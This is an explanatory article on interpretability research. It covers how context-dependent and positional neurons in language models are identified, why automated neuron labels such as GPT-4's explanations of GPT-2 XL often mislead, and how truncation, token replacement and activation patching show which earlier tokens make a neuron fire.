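The simple labels for these neurons have exceptions. Many of the code neurons stay quiet inside comments, which are written in ordinary English. The French neuron also fires on French names in text that isn't French, so it responds to the current token as well as to the context. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't rule out that other, rarer inputs also make these neurons fire.

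To test what the neurons do, the researchers set each one to zero on every token. Predictions became worse in the relevant type of text and hardly changed elsewhere. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing one neuron raised the loss on French by 8% on average. (Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so lower is better.) In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one neuron raised it by only 0.2%. Both models have context neurons, but no single neuron tested in the larger model was nearly as important.

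*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found more neurons of this type, including one that fires in medical abstracts and many that fire on any non-English text. The British-English neuron that Gibson traced in GPT-2 Small is also of this type. Its context is narrower, since British and American texts share a language and nearly all their vocabulary.

### The German neuron and the words it unlocks

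A neuron that fires because of earlier text can also determine whether later neurons fire. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) showed this for a German neuron in Pythia 70M, number 669 in layer 3. They trained a one-neuron probe on 16,000 activations from German and English parliamentary text, and it reached an F1 score of 0.97 on 4,000 other activations.

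The activations came from individual tokens, many of which look German on their own. But commas, numbers and proper names occur in both languages, and a neuron that responded only to German-looking tokens would miss them. The high score therefore suggests that the neuron uses context. This evidence is still correlational, because the study did not change earlier words to see when the neuron switches off.

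The interventions test how the neuron's activation affects the rest of the model. Quirke and colleagues fixed the activation at its average on English text, which signals "not German" to the rest of the model. This raised the loss on German text by more than 10%.

They then divided this effect into a direct and an indirect part, and found that both were large. To measure the direct part, they ran the model normally and saved the activations of all later layers. They then ran it again with the neuron fixed at its English value, but restored the saved activations in the later layers, so the neuron could affect the prediction only through what it adds to the residual stream itself. To measure the indirect part, they left the neuron alone and inserted the later layers' activations from a run in which it was fixed.

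The direct part is simple. The neuron's writing vector makes common German tokens more likely and has almost no effect on common English ones.

The German neuron also acts indirectly, through neurons in later layers that complete common German sequences. If the tokenizer splits "Vorschlag" (proposal) into "Vor", "sch" and "lag", a late neuron can make "lag" more likely after "Vor" and "sch", but it fires only if the German neuron is active. Quirke and colleagues call such sequences contextual n-grams (an n-gram is a run of n tokens). The late neuron's activation at "sch" therefore depends on both the token just before it and the words that mark the text as German, which may be far back.

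Quirke and colleagues chose 189 three-token sequences that depended strongly on the German neuron. Fixing the neuron at its English value more than doubled the loss on these sequences, and nearly all of the increase came through the indirect path. This result shows that the circuit exists, but it doesn't measure what share of German word endings rely on it.

EleutherAI saved copies of the Pythia models, called checkpoints, throughout training, so the researchers could follow how the circuit formed. The German neuron and the ability to complete the sequences both appeared around checkpoint 10, when the model was learning most of its general abilities. By checkpoint 13 the neuron had an F1 score of 0.9. Ablating it made almost no difference to the model's ability to complete the sequences until about checkpoint 30, but that ability gradually came to depend on the neuron over the rest of training.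 On German text as a whole, the loss from ablating the neuron rose from 0.4% at checkpoint 20 to over 10% at checkpoint 100.

It isn't clear why the connection formed, since the model's predictions of the sequences hardly improved as the dependence grew. Quirke and colleagues suggest that the connection reduces interference, because unrelated English text is less likely to activate a late neuron by accident if that neuron can fire only in German text.

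A neuron can also detect the language of a text accurately without contributing much to the model's predictions. At some point in training, 229 neurons in this small model detected German with an F1 score of at least 0.85. Most lost this ability between checkpoints 10 and 15, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss.

### Neurons that respond to position

Some neurons fire at one "the" and not at another because of where the word stands. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied these positional neurons in models from Meta's OPT family, the smallest with 125 million parameters and the largest with 66 billion. They recorded how often each neuron fired at each of 2,048 positions and calculated the mutual information between firing and position:

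I = (1/T) × sum over positions p of [ f_p × log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) × log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

T is the number of positions, f_p is the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position p, and f is its overall firing rate. A neuron that fires equally often at every position scores zero. One that always fires in the first half of a text and never in the second scores about 0.69 with natural logarithms. One that fires 60% of the time in the first half and 40% in the second scores about 0.02. Voita and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05.

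Some positional neurons in the smaller models switch on and off at regular intervals. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten of these neurons have the same pattern at different offsets, and together they cover every position. Their patterns were the same in Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code, which is good evidence that they don't depend on the text's content. Voita and colleagues did not intervene on the neurons, so their study doesn't establish what role the neurons play in prediction.

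Positional neurons in larger OPT models don't follow these regular patterns. Their patterns are looser, such as firing only before or after a certain position in the text. Voita and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models depend less on exact position. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports similar positional neurons in GPT-2, mostly in layers 0 to 2.

OPT and GPT-2 add a position vector to each token's embedding, so a positional neuron can get its information without attention. Voita and colleagues also trained a model without such vectors, and it still developed positional neurons, though not the regularly alternating ones. Token embeddings in that model contain nothing about position, so the information must come through attention. These neurons therefore depend on the length of the earlier text rather than its content.

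Comparisons of activations at the same token therefore need to control for position. If a neuron fires at a "the" late in a British text but not at one early in an American text, the cause may be the token's position rather than the text's spelling.

### Larger models since 2025

Most of the early cases come from models that are small by today's standards, but neurons in larger models can also depend on earlier text. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled neurons from every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that the eight preceding tokens explain their firing well only in the first three layers.

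Language neurons have also turned up in larger models. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, searched for them in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and two Aya-Expanse models, the larger with 32 billion parameters. They measured how often each neuron fires in each of 21 languages, turned these rates into shares that sum to one, and calculated the entropy of the shares:

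entropy = −(sum over languages of q × log q)

Here q is a language's share of the neuron's firing. The entropy is about 3.04 for a neuron that fires equally often in all 21 languages, and about 0.69 for one that fires only in Danish and Swedish, equally often in each. Gurgurov and colleagues removed neurons that were rarely active in any language, then kept the remaining neurons with the lowest entropy.

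In Llama-3.1-8B, these neurons are concentrated in layers 17 to 28 of 32, with few in the first half of the model. Related languages share many of them. Swedish and Danish, for example, share 290, about three quarters of each language's total.

To test their effect, Gurgurov and colleagues asked six simple questions, such as "How are you today?", in each language and tried to make the model answer in another. They switched off the neurons for the question's language and raised the activations of those for the target language. With the largest set of neurons they tried, Llama-3.1-8B answered in the target language 55.4% of the time. The method worked better for languages such as Chinese and German than for languages that probably had less text in the training data.

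The intervention shows that these neurons influence the language of the output. The evidence that earlier text makes them fire is weaker than for the Go neuron, because the entropy measure pools all the tokens of a language. A neuron that fired on every Chinese character, whatever came before, would also count as specific to Chinese. Such neurons could partly explain why Chinese, Hindi and Tibetan have more language-specific neurons than languages in the Latin alphabet, and share few with them. Comparing the same token across languages, as Gurnee and colleagues did with "return", would help show whether the neurons respond to earlier text or only to the current token.

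Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reasons through questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 neurons with a large estimated influence on the answer and picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions. Some of the 23 respond to Texas, which the question doesn't mention, so any information they contribute about the state must come from "Dallas". When the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of a different state.

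Another of the 23, in layer 23, has the automatically written description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". By this account, the neuron fires on the common word "is" only when the text is about state capitals. Arora and colleagues varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value on 50 such questions. In most of them, changing this neuron alone switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

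The neuron clearly has a strong effect on the answer. The claim that the subject of state capitals makes it fire at "is" comes from the neuron's description, which a language model wrote after comparing the neuron's activations with the surrounding text. The steering test changed the neuron's activation but not the question, so it doesn't show which earlier words must be present for the neuron to fire.

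## What goes wrong when a neuron is named after the token it fires on?

If a researcher looks up the British-English neuron in GPT-2 Small and sees that it fires strongly on "the", the obvious label is "the word 'the'". This label wrongly implies that the neuron also fires on "the" in an article about Texas. Anyone searching a list of labels for "British" would also miss the neuron.

### The label names the wrong word

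The mistake is easiest to see when the earlier word that triggers the neuron is close by. EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, because the unit doesn't fire on most uses of "stop". The label "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, because it leaves out "won't". To label the unit correctly, one has to know every earlier word that can trigger it.

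*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, that GPT-4 had labelled as responding to the word "most" and to words of comparison. The neuron fired on "most" in a sentence with "for most people", but not in "She is the most talented artist in the group". Later words can't affect the neuron, so the difference must come from the words before "most" or from the position of "most" in the text. A better label might mention a preposition before "most", though two sentences are too few to tell.

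### One trigger can look like many meanings

The comma neuron in GPT-2 and the Go neuron in Pythia 1B each respond to one property of the earlier text, but they fire on many different tokens. A display that draws attention only to those tokens makes the neurons seem to respond to unrelated things.

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it seems to respond to several unrelated concepts. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this observation from its best-known explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A neuron can also seem polysemantic because researchers overlooked a trigger earlier in the text. It may then fire on many unrelated tokens while responding to the same thing each time.

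An experiment can test whether a neuron has a separate meaning for each word it fires on or responds to context those words share. Suppose a neuron fires on "but", "London" and "seven", each time just after a comma. If removing the comma stops it firing in all three places, all three responses depend on the comma. If the neuron has three meanings, each tied to its own word, it should keep firing without the comma. Some neurons do have several unrelated triggers, such as the one in Pythia 70M that responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", so context can't explain every case.

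The common factor can be hard to find, even when a language model is used to search for it. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the units of language models, an explaining model analyzed a unit that fired most strongly on tokens including "site", "for", "aid", "giving", a hyphen, an equals sign and a full stop. It found no pattern in these tokens. It then compared the tokens that came next, found that "identifying" appeared several times, and suggested as a possible explanation that the unit anticipates that word.

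A tool designed to find several meanings could make this error worse. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents that work together to explain polysemantic neurons, beginning with broad explanations of high-activation excerpts. If the agents assumed that the different tokens the comma neuron fires on reflected different functions, they could mistake its one function for many.

### The excerpt is too short

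In one of Neuronpedia's labelling methods, the explaining model sees 24 tokens around the neuron's highest activation, along with the firing token itself and the ten next tokens that the unit most promotes. If the window is centred on the firing token, about twelve tokens come before it. Suppose that one token in fifty in a British text has a telltale spelling, and that these tokens fall at random. The chance that a stretch of twelve contains none of them is 0.98¹², or about 78%. Most windows that show the British-English neuron firing at "the" would then contain no earlier sign of why it fires. (The strongest examples probably come from passages with more such spellings, so the figure for them should be lower.)

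This happens when the model has read a long text and the display shows only part of it. A different problem arises when the model itself receives only a short excerpt. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL from excerpts of 64 tokens, and public dashboards often use 128. The model never receives the text before the excerpt, so whatever made the neuron fire must be in the excerpt. But a neuron whose trigger usually lies further back may hardly fire at all, and its label will then come from the rare excerpts in which something nearby activates it.

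Even in a 64-token excerpt, a token has only 31.5 tokens before it on average, since the first has none and the last has 63. Whether that is enough context depends on how far back the tokens that affect a neuron are, which gradients can help to measure.

### Words tested on their own

One could also give the model single words and record which ones activate the neuron. This test would probably miss the neurons in Pythia that respond to "social security", since neither word alone would reveal what they do. It would probably also miss the late neuron that helps to complete "Vorschlag", which does not fire on "sch" alone.

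It helps to look at longer phrases. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe a method called Summarize and Score (SASC) in *Automated Interpretability*. SASC treats a neuron as a function that turns a text into a number. It collects the short phrases that give the highest numbers, has a language model summarise them, and generates new text to fit the summary. The score is how many standard deviations higher the neuron's average activation is on this text than on unrelated text. Atkinson and Feucht note that the results depend heavily on the length of the phrases, and that longer phrases take more computing time.

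SASC recovered the correct description for 88% of the artificial units it was tested on, whose meanings were known. Those units measured how close a text was to a description such as "related to math", so the test didn't include cases where a neuron fires on one token because of words much earlier in the text. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well SASC would work on context neurons.

Testing a neuron on isolated words can also give a misleading positive result. In the earlier invented example, the head spread its attention evenly over 100 tokens, thirty of them British spellings, and the neuron's pre-activation at "the" was 0.8. When only the beginning-of-text token comes before "the", there are no British spellings for the head to attend to, and the pre-activation is −0.7. But if the text is just "colour", the head splits its attention between that word and the beginning-of-text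 token and contributes 0.5 × 5.0 = 2.5. If "colour" adds the same +0.2 as the current token that "the" did, the pre-activation is −0.7 + 2.5 = 1.8. The neuron fires more strongly at the lone word than it did at "the" in the British text, so the researcher might conclude that it detects "colour".

### How GPT-4 labelled 307,200 neurons

Bills and colleagues automated the reading of maximum-activating examples, and their work shows how these errors can get into a large set of labels. The neurons came from a subject model, GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. GPT-4 served as both the explainer, which writes the labels, and the simulator, which tests them.

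*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how an OpenAI team used GPT-4 to explain neurons in another language model. The team ran that model on 60,000 random excerpts and recorded each neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token. They gave these to GPT-4 as a list, one token per line with its activation beside it, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.

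The simulator then receives the explanation and other excerpts, without the real activations, and predicts the activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the two sets of numbers:

score = covariance(predicted, actual) / [sd(predicted) × sd(actual)]

Here sd is the standard deviation over all tokens in the test. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the real activations, and a score near 0 means the two have little or no linear relation.

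Correlation is a cheap substitute for a more demanding test, ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions and lets the subject model continue. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which in simplified notation is:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

D(predicted) measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the neuron takes its predicted values. D(average) measures the same change when the neuron takes its average activation everywhere. An explanation scores 1 if using the predicted values doesn't change the output, and 0 if they do no better than the average. Bills and colleagues found that correlation tracked this score reasonably well, and mostly used correlation.

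Most explanations scored poorly. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) reports an average score of 0.15, with lower scores in deeper layers. In a summary with the same title as the paper, OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. According to Lee and colleagues, the 1,000 best were mostly for neurons in early layers. We would expect this pattern if neurons in later layers depend more on earlier text and the labels leave that text out. But neurons in later layers may also respond to things that are harder to put into words, and we can't separate these causes using the scores alone.

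The OpenAI team found neurons that depend on context, including a "don't stop" neuron and a "pattern break" neuron, and observed that explanations were overly broad. They also compared GPT-4's explanations with a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation for each token. The table predicts the same activation for "return" in Go as in any other language, so a neuron whose activations it predicts badly is a good candidate for one that depends on context. Such comparisons led the team to neurons that respond to similes.

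OpenAI also notes that the explanations describe when a neuron fires, but not the mechanism that makes it fire. Even an explanation with a high score therefore describes only a correlation, and it could fail badly on text unlike the test excerpts.

These labels have a reasonable defence. The explainer sees the whole excerpt, including the words before the token the neuron fires on, and the trigger must be in that excerpt because the subject model read nothing else. GPT-4 can write a label like "the word 'stop' after 'don't'". Many neurons in early layers do respond only to the current token. The first-layer neurons of a Pythia model, for example, can't respond to anything else.

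The explainer still has to guess which earlier words matter, usually without a good comparison. Five excerpts in which "stop" follows "don't" don't show whether "stop" alone would have made the neuron fire. Excerpts where "stop" appears and the neuron doesn't fire would help, but choosing the highest activations tends to leave them out. Scores improved when the team asked GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and revised the explanations based on the neuron's activations on them.

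The format of the list may also be a problem, since a text with a number after every token is hard to follow. Lee and colleagues tried a simpler prompt that gives the plain excerpt followed by a list of its most activating tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 there was no significant difference, so the format seems to matter less for a stronger model. The new prompt is also less than half as long, which leaves room for longer excerpts. But Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether the new explanations mention earlier words more often, and listing the firing tokens separately could even draw the explainer's attention away from earlier words.

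### A high score can hide a label that is too broad

Simulation scoring penalises a label for omitting the trigger only when the test excerpts contain the firing word without that trigger. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 at "stop" after "don't" and 0 everywhere else. The test uses ten excerpts of 64 tokens, five chosen for high activations and five at random, and the neuron fires once in each of the first five. A simulator given the label "the word 'stop'" predicts 1 at every "stop" and 0 elsewhere. If no other "stop" occurs in the 640 tokens, the label gets a perfect score of 1. If there is one other "stop", the score is still about 0.91. The label could get either score and still be wrong for most uses of "stop" in ordinary text.

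Huang and colleagues make the same argument with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". If n is the share of excerpts in the corpus that contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is:

1 − (1 − n)⁵

For n = 1%, this is about 5%, so the test would usually miss the error.

They therefore tested labels on new text. They took 300 neurons at random from those with scores of at least 0.8, had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit each label, and put these into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for words on which each neuron fired and checked whether the label covered them. The neurons fired on 64% of the items that fit their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the items on which the neurons fired. Within this group, the original score didn't help tell good labels from bad ones, as its correlation with the new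 measure was −0.1. However, all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation.

Context probably explains some of these failures, but it isn't clear how many. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It may depend on something earlier in the text, or it may respond more strongly to "Wednesday". The effect of context is clearer with "most" because the word stays the same. A neuron that needs a whole paragraph of context would also fail to fire in a test made of single sentences, even if its label were right for the texts in which it normally fires.

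Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labels identify neurons that affect the model's behaviour. In one task, GPT-2 XL had to complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". They replaced certain neurons' activations with those from a sentence naming another country, then checked whether the answer changed to that country's capital. On most tasks of this kind, choosing neurons by GPT-4's explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random, so the labels would have been little help to someone editing the model. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words in the test prompts worked much better.

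### One BERT neuron with three labels

The choice of texts can change a neuron's label even when each text is shown in full. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activate neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an earlier Google model that reads a sentence in both directions. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described historical events. In a sample from novels, they described characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

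To find out how common this is, the researchers annotated sets of ten top-activating sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons. Two annotators looked at each set, and both found a pattern in 80% of them, compared with 14% for sets of random sentences. The patterns changed with the source of the text, and a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

Cut-off text can't account for this, because BERT read each sentence separately and the annotators saw the whole sentence. They also had no firing token to mislead them, because every activation came from the same special token, placed before each sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final vector at that token, not a hidden unit of an MLP layer. Every word of the sentence comes after the token, so a model that can use only earlier words couldn't use any of them there.

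The annotators could still have missed which words in the sentence mattered. For example, all nine sentences that the paper quotes for neuron 221 contain a proper name, so names might be a trigger common to the three datasets. But names are frequent in such texts, and the researchers didn't change any words to test what the neuron depends on. The illusion was also just as common for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of the 768 numbers. This counts against the idea of a missed trigger, because there is little reason to expect each random direction to have a single one.

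Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three other causes. The four datasets occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region for each dataset. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the top ten often share a topic even if the neuron doesn't respond to that topic specifically. The third cause is variation between annotators, one of whom recorded 1.6 patterns per direction while another recorded 0.56.

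In models that read left to right, context could produce a similar effect in another way. If every excerpt in a dataset is Go code, a Go neuron is active almost throughout, and small differences between the current tokens determine which excerpts rank highest. The neuron might then be labeled "closing brackets", because it is easy to overlook the context that all the excerpts share. In a mixed dataset, the same neuron would be active in the Go files and quiet elsewhere, and "Go code" would be the obvious label.

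Using mixed data is therefore a sensible precaution. Neo and colleagues argue that their study of next-token neurons may avoid the illusion, partly because each set of top prompts came from at least two parts of a varied collection of texts. They add that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one type of text.

### Does a neuron have one job?

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata revived the question of how many neurons are really polysemantic. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

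Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*, a survey of the reactions, that the jump from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% does not compare like with like. A closer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. Cammarata also looked at it again and now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* in the Hindustan Times. GPT-2 XL hasn't changed since 2023, so the increase must come from better tools and a different standard for what counts as understood.

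Cammarata attributes the increase less to context than to neurons starting to detect related things as they grow during training, which the essay calls recursive generalization. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr", but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali that turned out to stand for "pr" words once decoded or translated. In both cases, the unifying idea is in the text on which the neuron fires, so a distant trigger isn't needed to explain the variety.

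A note on the audit describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and seemed to have unrelated functions as well. Cammarata found that "boat" was the next word in many of the seemingly unrelated cases, and that the tool had missed this because it "only looked backward when judging context". The tool ignored the words that follow, which is the opposite error from cutting off the words that come before.

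If a neuron fires just before "boat", it can't be responding to that word, because the model hasn't processed it yet. Something in the current token or the earlier text must have made "boat" likely. "Boat comes next" therefore describes well what the neuron helps to predict, but not which earlier words activate it. OpenAI's summary gives a similar example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and it would fire on the same token in either case.

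Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (IBTimes UK) reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata uses the Titanic neuron to show how much the threshold matters. The neuron fires weakly on other voyages and steam engines, which one could count as part of the same function or as separate functions.

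Labels that describe context are open to this objection too. "Text about travel" could fit almost any list of firing tokens that came from travel writing. "Go code" is much better because it implies that the neuron will not fire at "return" in a Python file, which anyone can check. A label that names an earlier trigger is even more specific. If "London" is supposed to make a neuron fire at a later "the", replacing "London" and leaving "the" alone should substantially reduce the neuron's activation at "the".

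## How can changing the text or blocking attention show which earlier tokens matter?

To test whether "London" makes a neuron fire at a later "the", we can replace "London", or we can leave the text alone and change the model's computation, for example by blocking attention from "the" to "London". Either way, we keep the firing token "the" fixed and measure one number, the neuron's activation there. The text can end at that token, since later tokens can't affect this activation.

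Most studies that use these tests measure the model's answer rather than a neuron's activation. The same procedures work for neurons, but the effects may differ in size from those reported. One advantage of measuring a neuron is that later layers can't hide or undo the effect.

### Cutting the context from the left

Truncation measures how much of the preceding text a neuron needs. Starting from the firing token alone, we add earlier tokens back one at a time, nearest first, until the activation reaches a chosen share of its original value:

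shortest sufficient context = smallest k for which a(last k tokens) ≥ c × a(full text)

Here a is the activation at the firing token and c is the chosen share. Neo and colleagues set c to 80% when they shortened prompts for next-token neurons. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) applies the same idea to a whole model by searching for the fewest final tokens that let the model predict the next token correctly and confidently. *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (2025) applies it to the hidden layers of speech models.

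One can also work in the other direction, cutting tokens from the start of the text until the activation falls below a threshold. The two directions agree only if extra context never lowers the activation. Suppose the threshold is 2.0 and the activation is 4.0 with all 100 tokens, 1.5 with the last 60 and 3.0 with the last 10. Cutting from the start stops with more than 60 tokens left, but adding tokens backward from the firing token stops at 10 or fewer.

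Models' predictions show such reversals. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) reports that the probability of a target word in Qwen2.5-14B was 0.223 after three repetitions in the preceding text and only 0.065 after thirty. Recording the activation at every context length is therefore safer than stopping at the first length that passes.

The shortened text should keep the beginning-of-text token. In the earlier example, "London" and that token each had an attention weight of 0.5. Without the beginning-of-text token, "London" would get the whole weight, and the pre-activation would rise from 1.3 to 3.3 even though no word had changed. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes a related finding that models limited to a window of recent text recover much of their lost performance if they can also read a few tokens from the beginning of the text.

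A short context can also be sufficient because of a token that hardly mattered in the full text. For example, the neuron whose trigger is spread over thirty British spellings has a pre-activation of 0.8, to which each spelling adds 0.05. If we cut the text down to the beginning-of-text token, "colour", one neutral word and "the", then "colour" has an attention weight of 0.25 and contributes 1.25. The pre-activation is now 0.55, more than half the original. We would conclude from truncation that the neuron needs two words of context, although in the full text it depended on thirty.

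### Neuron to Graph

*N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) combined truncation with replacement in an algorithm that automatically describes a neuron. A month later, *Neuron to Graph* applied the algorithm to all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer model in about 48 hours on one graphics card.

For each neuron, the algorithm starts from ten maximum-activating examples. In each one it finds the token with the highest activation and grows the context leftwards until at least half of that activation has returned. It then replaces each remaining token in turn with a special padding token and calculates an importance score:

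importance = 1 − a(token replaced) / a(token present)

If replacing a token lowers the activation from 4.0 to 1.0, its importance is 0.75, which is the threshold that Foote and colleagues chose for counting a token as important. A negative score means that the token had been holding the activation down. (For a gated neuron the score can exceed 1, because a replacement can reverse the activation's sign.)

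Next, a second language model generates substitute words for each important token. The algorithm keeps the new texts in which the activation stays above half its previous value, which shows, for example, whether other words can replace "London". It stores the results as a tree of token sequences, read backwards from the firing token. Unimportant positions match any token.

Such a tree can predict where the neuron will fire in new text. *Neuron to Graph* tested the trees on ten more high-activation examples per neuron and compared them with two simple lookup tables. One table stored only the firing token, and the other also stored the exact five tokens before it.

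| Prediction based on | F1, first layer | F1, last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Firing token alone | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Firing token and exact five tokens before it | 0.17 | 0.28 |

In every layer, the trees predicted when a neuron would fire better than the firing token alone did, so the context they record helps. The table of exact sequences was almost always right when it predicted firing in the first layer, but it predicted only 13% of the firings, because most contexts never recur word for word.

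By the last layer, only 38% of the trees' predicted firings were correct on average. The researchers think this is because later neurons respond to more abstract things, which ten examples can't cover. The storage format probably contributes too, because each unimportant position matches exactly one token, so the tree recognises a trigger only at distances that occurred in its examples. The results may also overstate how well the method works, since all the test texts strongly activated the neuron and the model used an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret.

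Truncation and replacement give consistent results for one neuron in layer 4 (counting from zero). The neuron depends on the phrase "category: reptiles" and on an earlier "idae", the ending of scientific names such as "Gekkonidae". As the context grows, the activation jumps where "idae" enters, and the importance score is high at the same places. The researchers also searched the trees for tokens that appear both as context and as firing tokens, and found a neuron that fires on almost any token that continues a repeated sequence such as "ab … ab".

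### Replacing a token with a matched alternative

Deleting a token, unlike replacing it with another, moves every later token one place to the left. A neuron that responds to position could therefore change its activation because the firing token, "the", has moved, whatever the deleted word was. Cutting off the start of the text moves the firing token much further.

Deleting a token also changes how much attention each remaining token receives. In the spread-out example, replacing one "colour" with a neutral word lowers the pre-activation by 0.05, but deleting it lowers the pre-activation by only about 0.035, because the other 29 British spellings now make up a slightly larger share of the text. Deleting a neutral word raises the pre-activation by about 0.015.

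A third problem is that deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, such as "She moved to in May." If the activation changes, the neuron may be responding to the broken sentence rather than to the loss of the word. Replacing the word with a padding token keeps the later tokens in position, but a padding token in the middle of a sentence is just as unnatural.

Early work on locating facts in language models had a similar difficulty because it corrupted words by adding random noise to their embeddings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared this with swapping in another word, which leaves a valid text of the kind the model normally reads. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also recommends swaps. It points out that slightly weaker noise can fail to corrupt anything, so that the model still gives the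 right answer.

A swap also lets the researcher choose which property of a word to change. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest comparing it with "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of question. Translating the original prompt into Italian would change the language but keep the landmark. For the neuron that fires after "London", we could replace "London" with "Leeds", "Paris" or "Texas". If "Leeds" keeps the activation high and the other two lower it, the neuron probably responds to British places. If all three lower it, the neuron may respond to London itself.

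The new word must have the same number of tokens as the old one, which limits the choice. In a recent experiment that moved names around within a text, 86% of the names could be matched in length. It also helps to try several alternatives, because any single replacement may have an effect of its own. For example, replacing "London" with "Texas", which scored −3.0 in the first example, lowers the pre-activation by 3.5, while a word that scores zero would lower it by 2.0.

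### When changing one token shows nothing

In the spread-out example, replacing any one word with a neutral one changes the pre-activation by at most 0.05, but replacing all thirty British spellings lowers it from 0.8 to −0.7. Someone who tested one token at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that the earlier text doesn't matter.

Replacing one word at a time can also fail to show which words matter when either of two words is enough to make the neuron fire. Suppose a text contains both "London" and "BBC", and a head gives each of them nine times as much weight as the beginning-of-text token and almost nothing to other words. The value copied from each name scores 4.0. Together the names have about 95% of the weight, so the head contributes 3.79, and with −0.7 from everything else the pre-activation is 3.09. If we replace "London" with a neutral word, "BBC" takes over most of the freed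 weight and the pre-activation falls only to 2.90. The same happens if we replace "BBC" instead. If we replace both, it falls to −0.7 and the neuron stops firing.

Models can also reconstruct missing information from the rest of a text. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) deleted, replaced, misspelled or interrupted words in prompts for five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models often still gave the right answer, though less often as the damage increased. Small models trained only on undamaged number sequences also recovered from damage. Garg and Beck measured answers, but a neuron deep in a model could behave the same way. If it still fires after "London" is removed, the rest of the text may have made the place clear.

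We can partly solve these problems by testing tokens in groups. A text of 100 tokens has 4,950 pairs and more than 10³⁰ possible groups, so we can't test them all. We can start with whole sentences, find those whose replacement lowers the activation, and then divide them into smaller parts. We can also group words by a shared property, such as all British spellings or all place names.

The other remedy is to test both removing and adding a word. Removing it from a text where the neuron fires shows whether it is necessary there, and adding it to a similar text where the neuron doesn't fire shows whether it is sufficient. In the example with two names, neither name is necessary but each is sufficient, since either name alone gives a pre-activation of 2.90.

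In the reverse case, a neuron needs two words at once. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary neuron that fires at "Peace" when an attention head has copied "Nobel" there from the previous token. Removing either word stops the neuron firing, but adding either one alone to a text of random words has no effect, so testing only for sufficiency would miss both.

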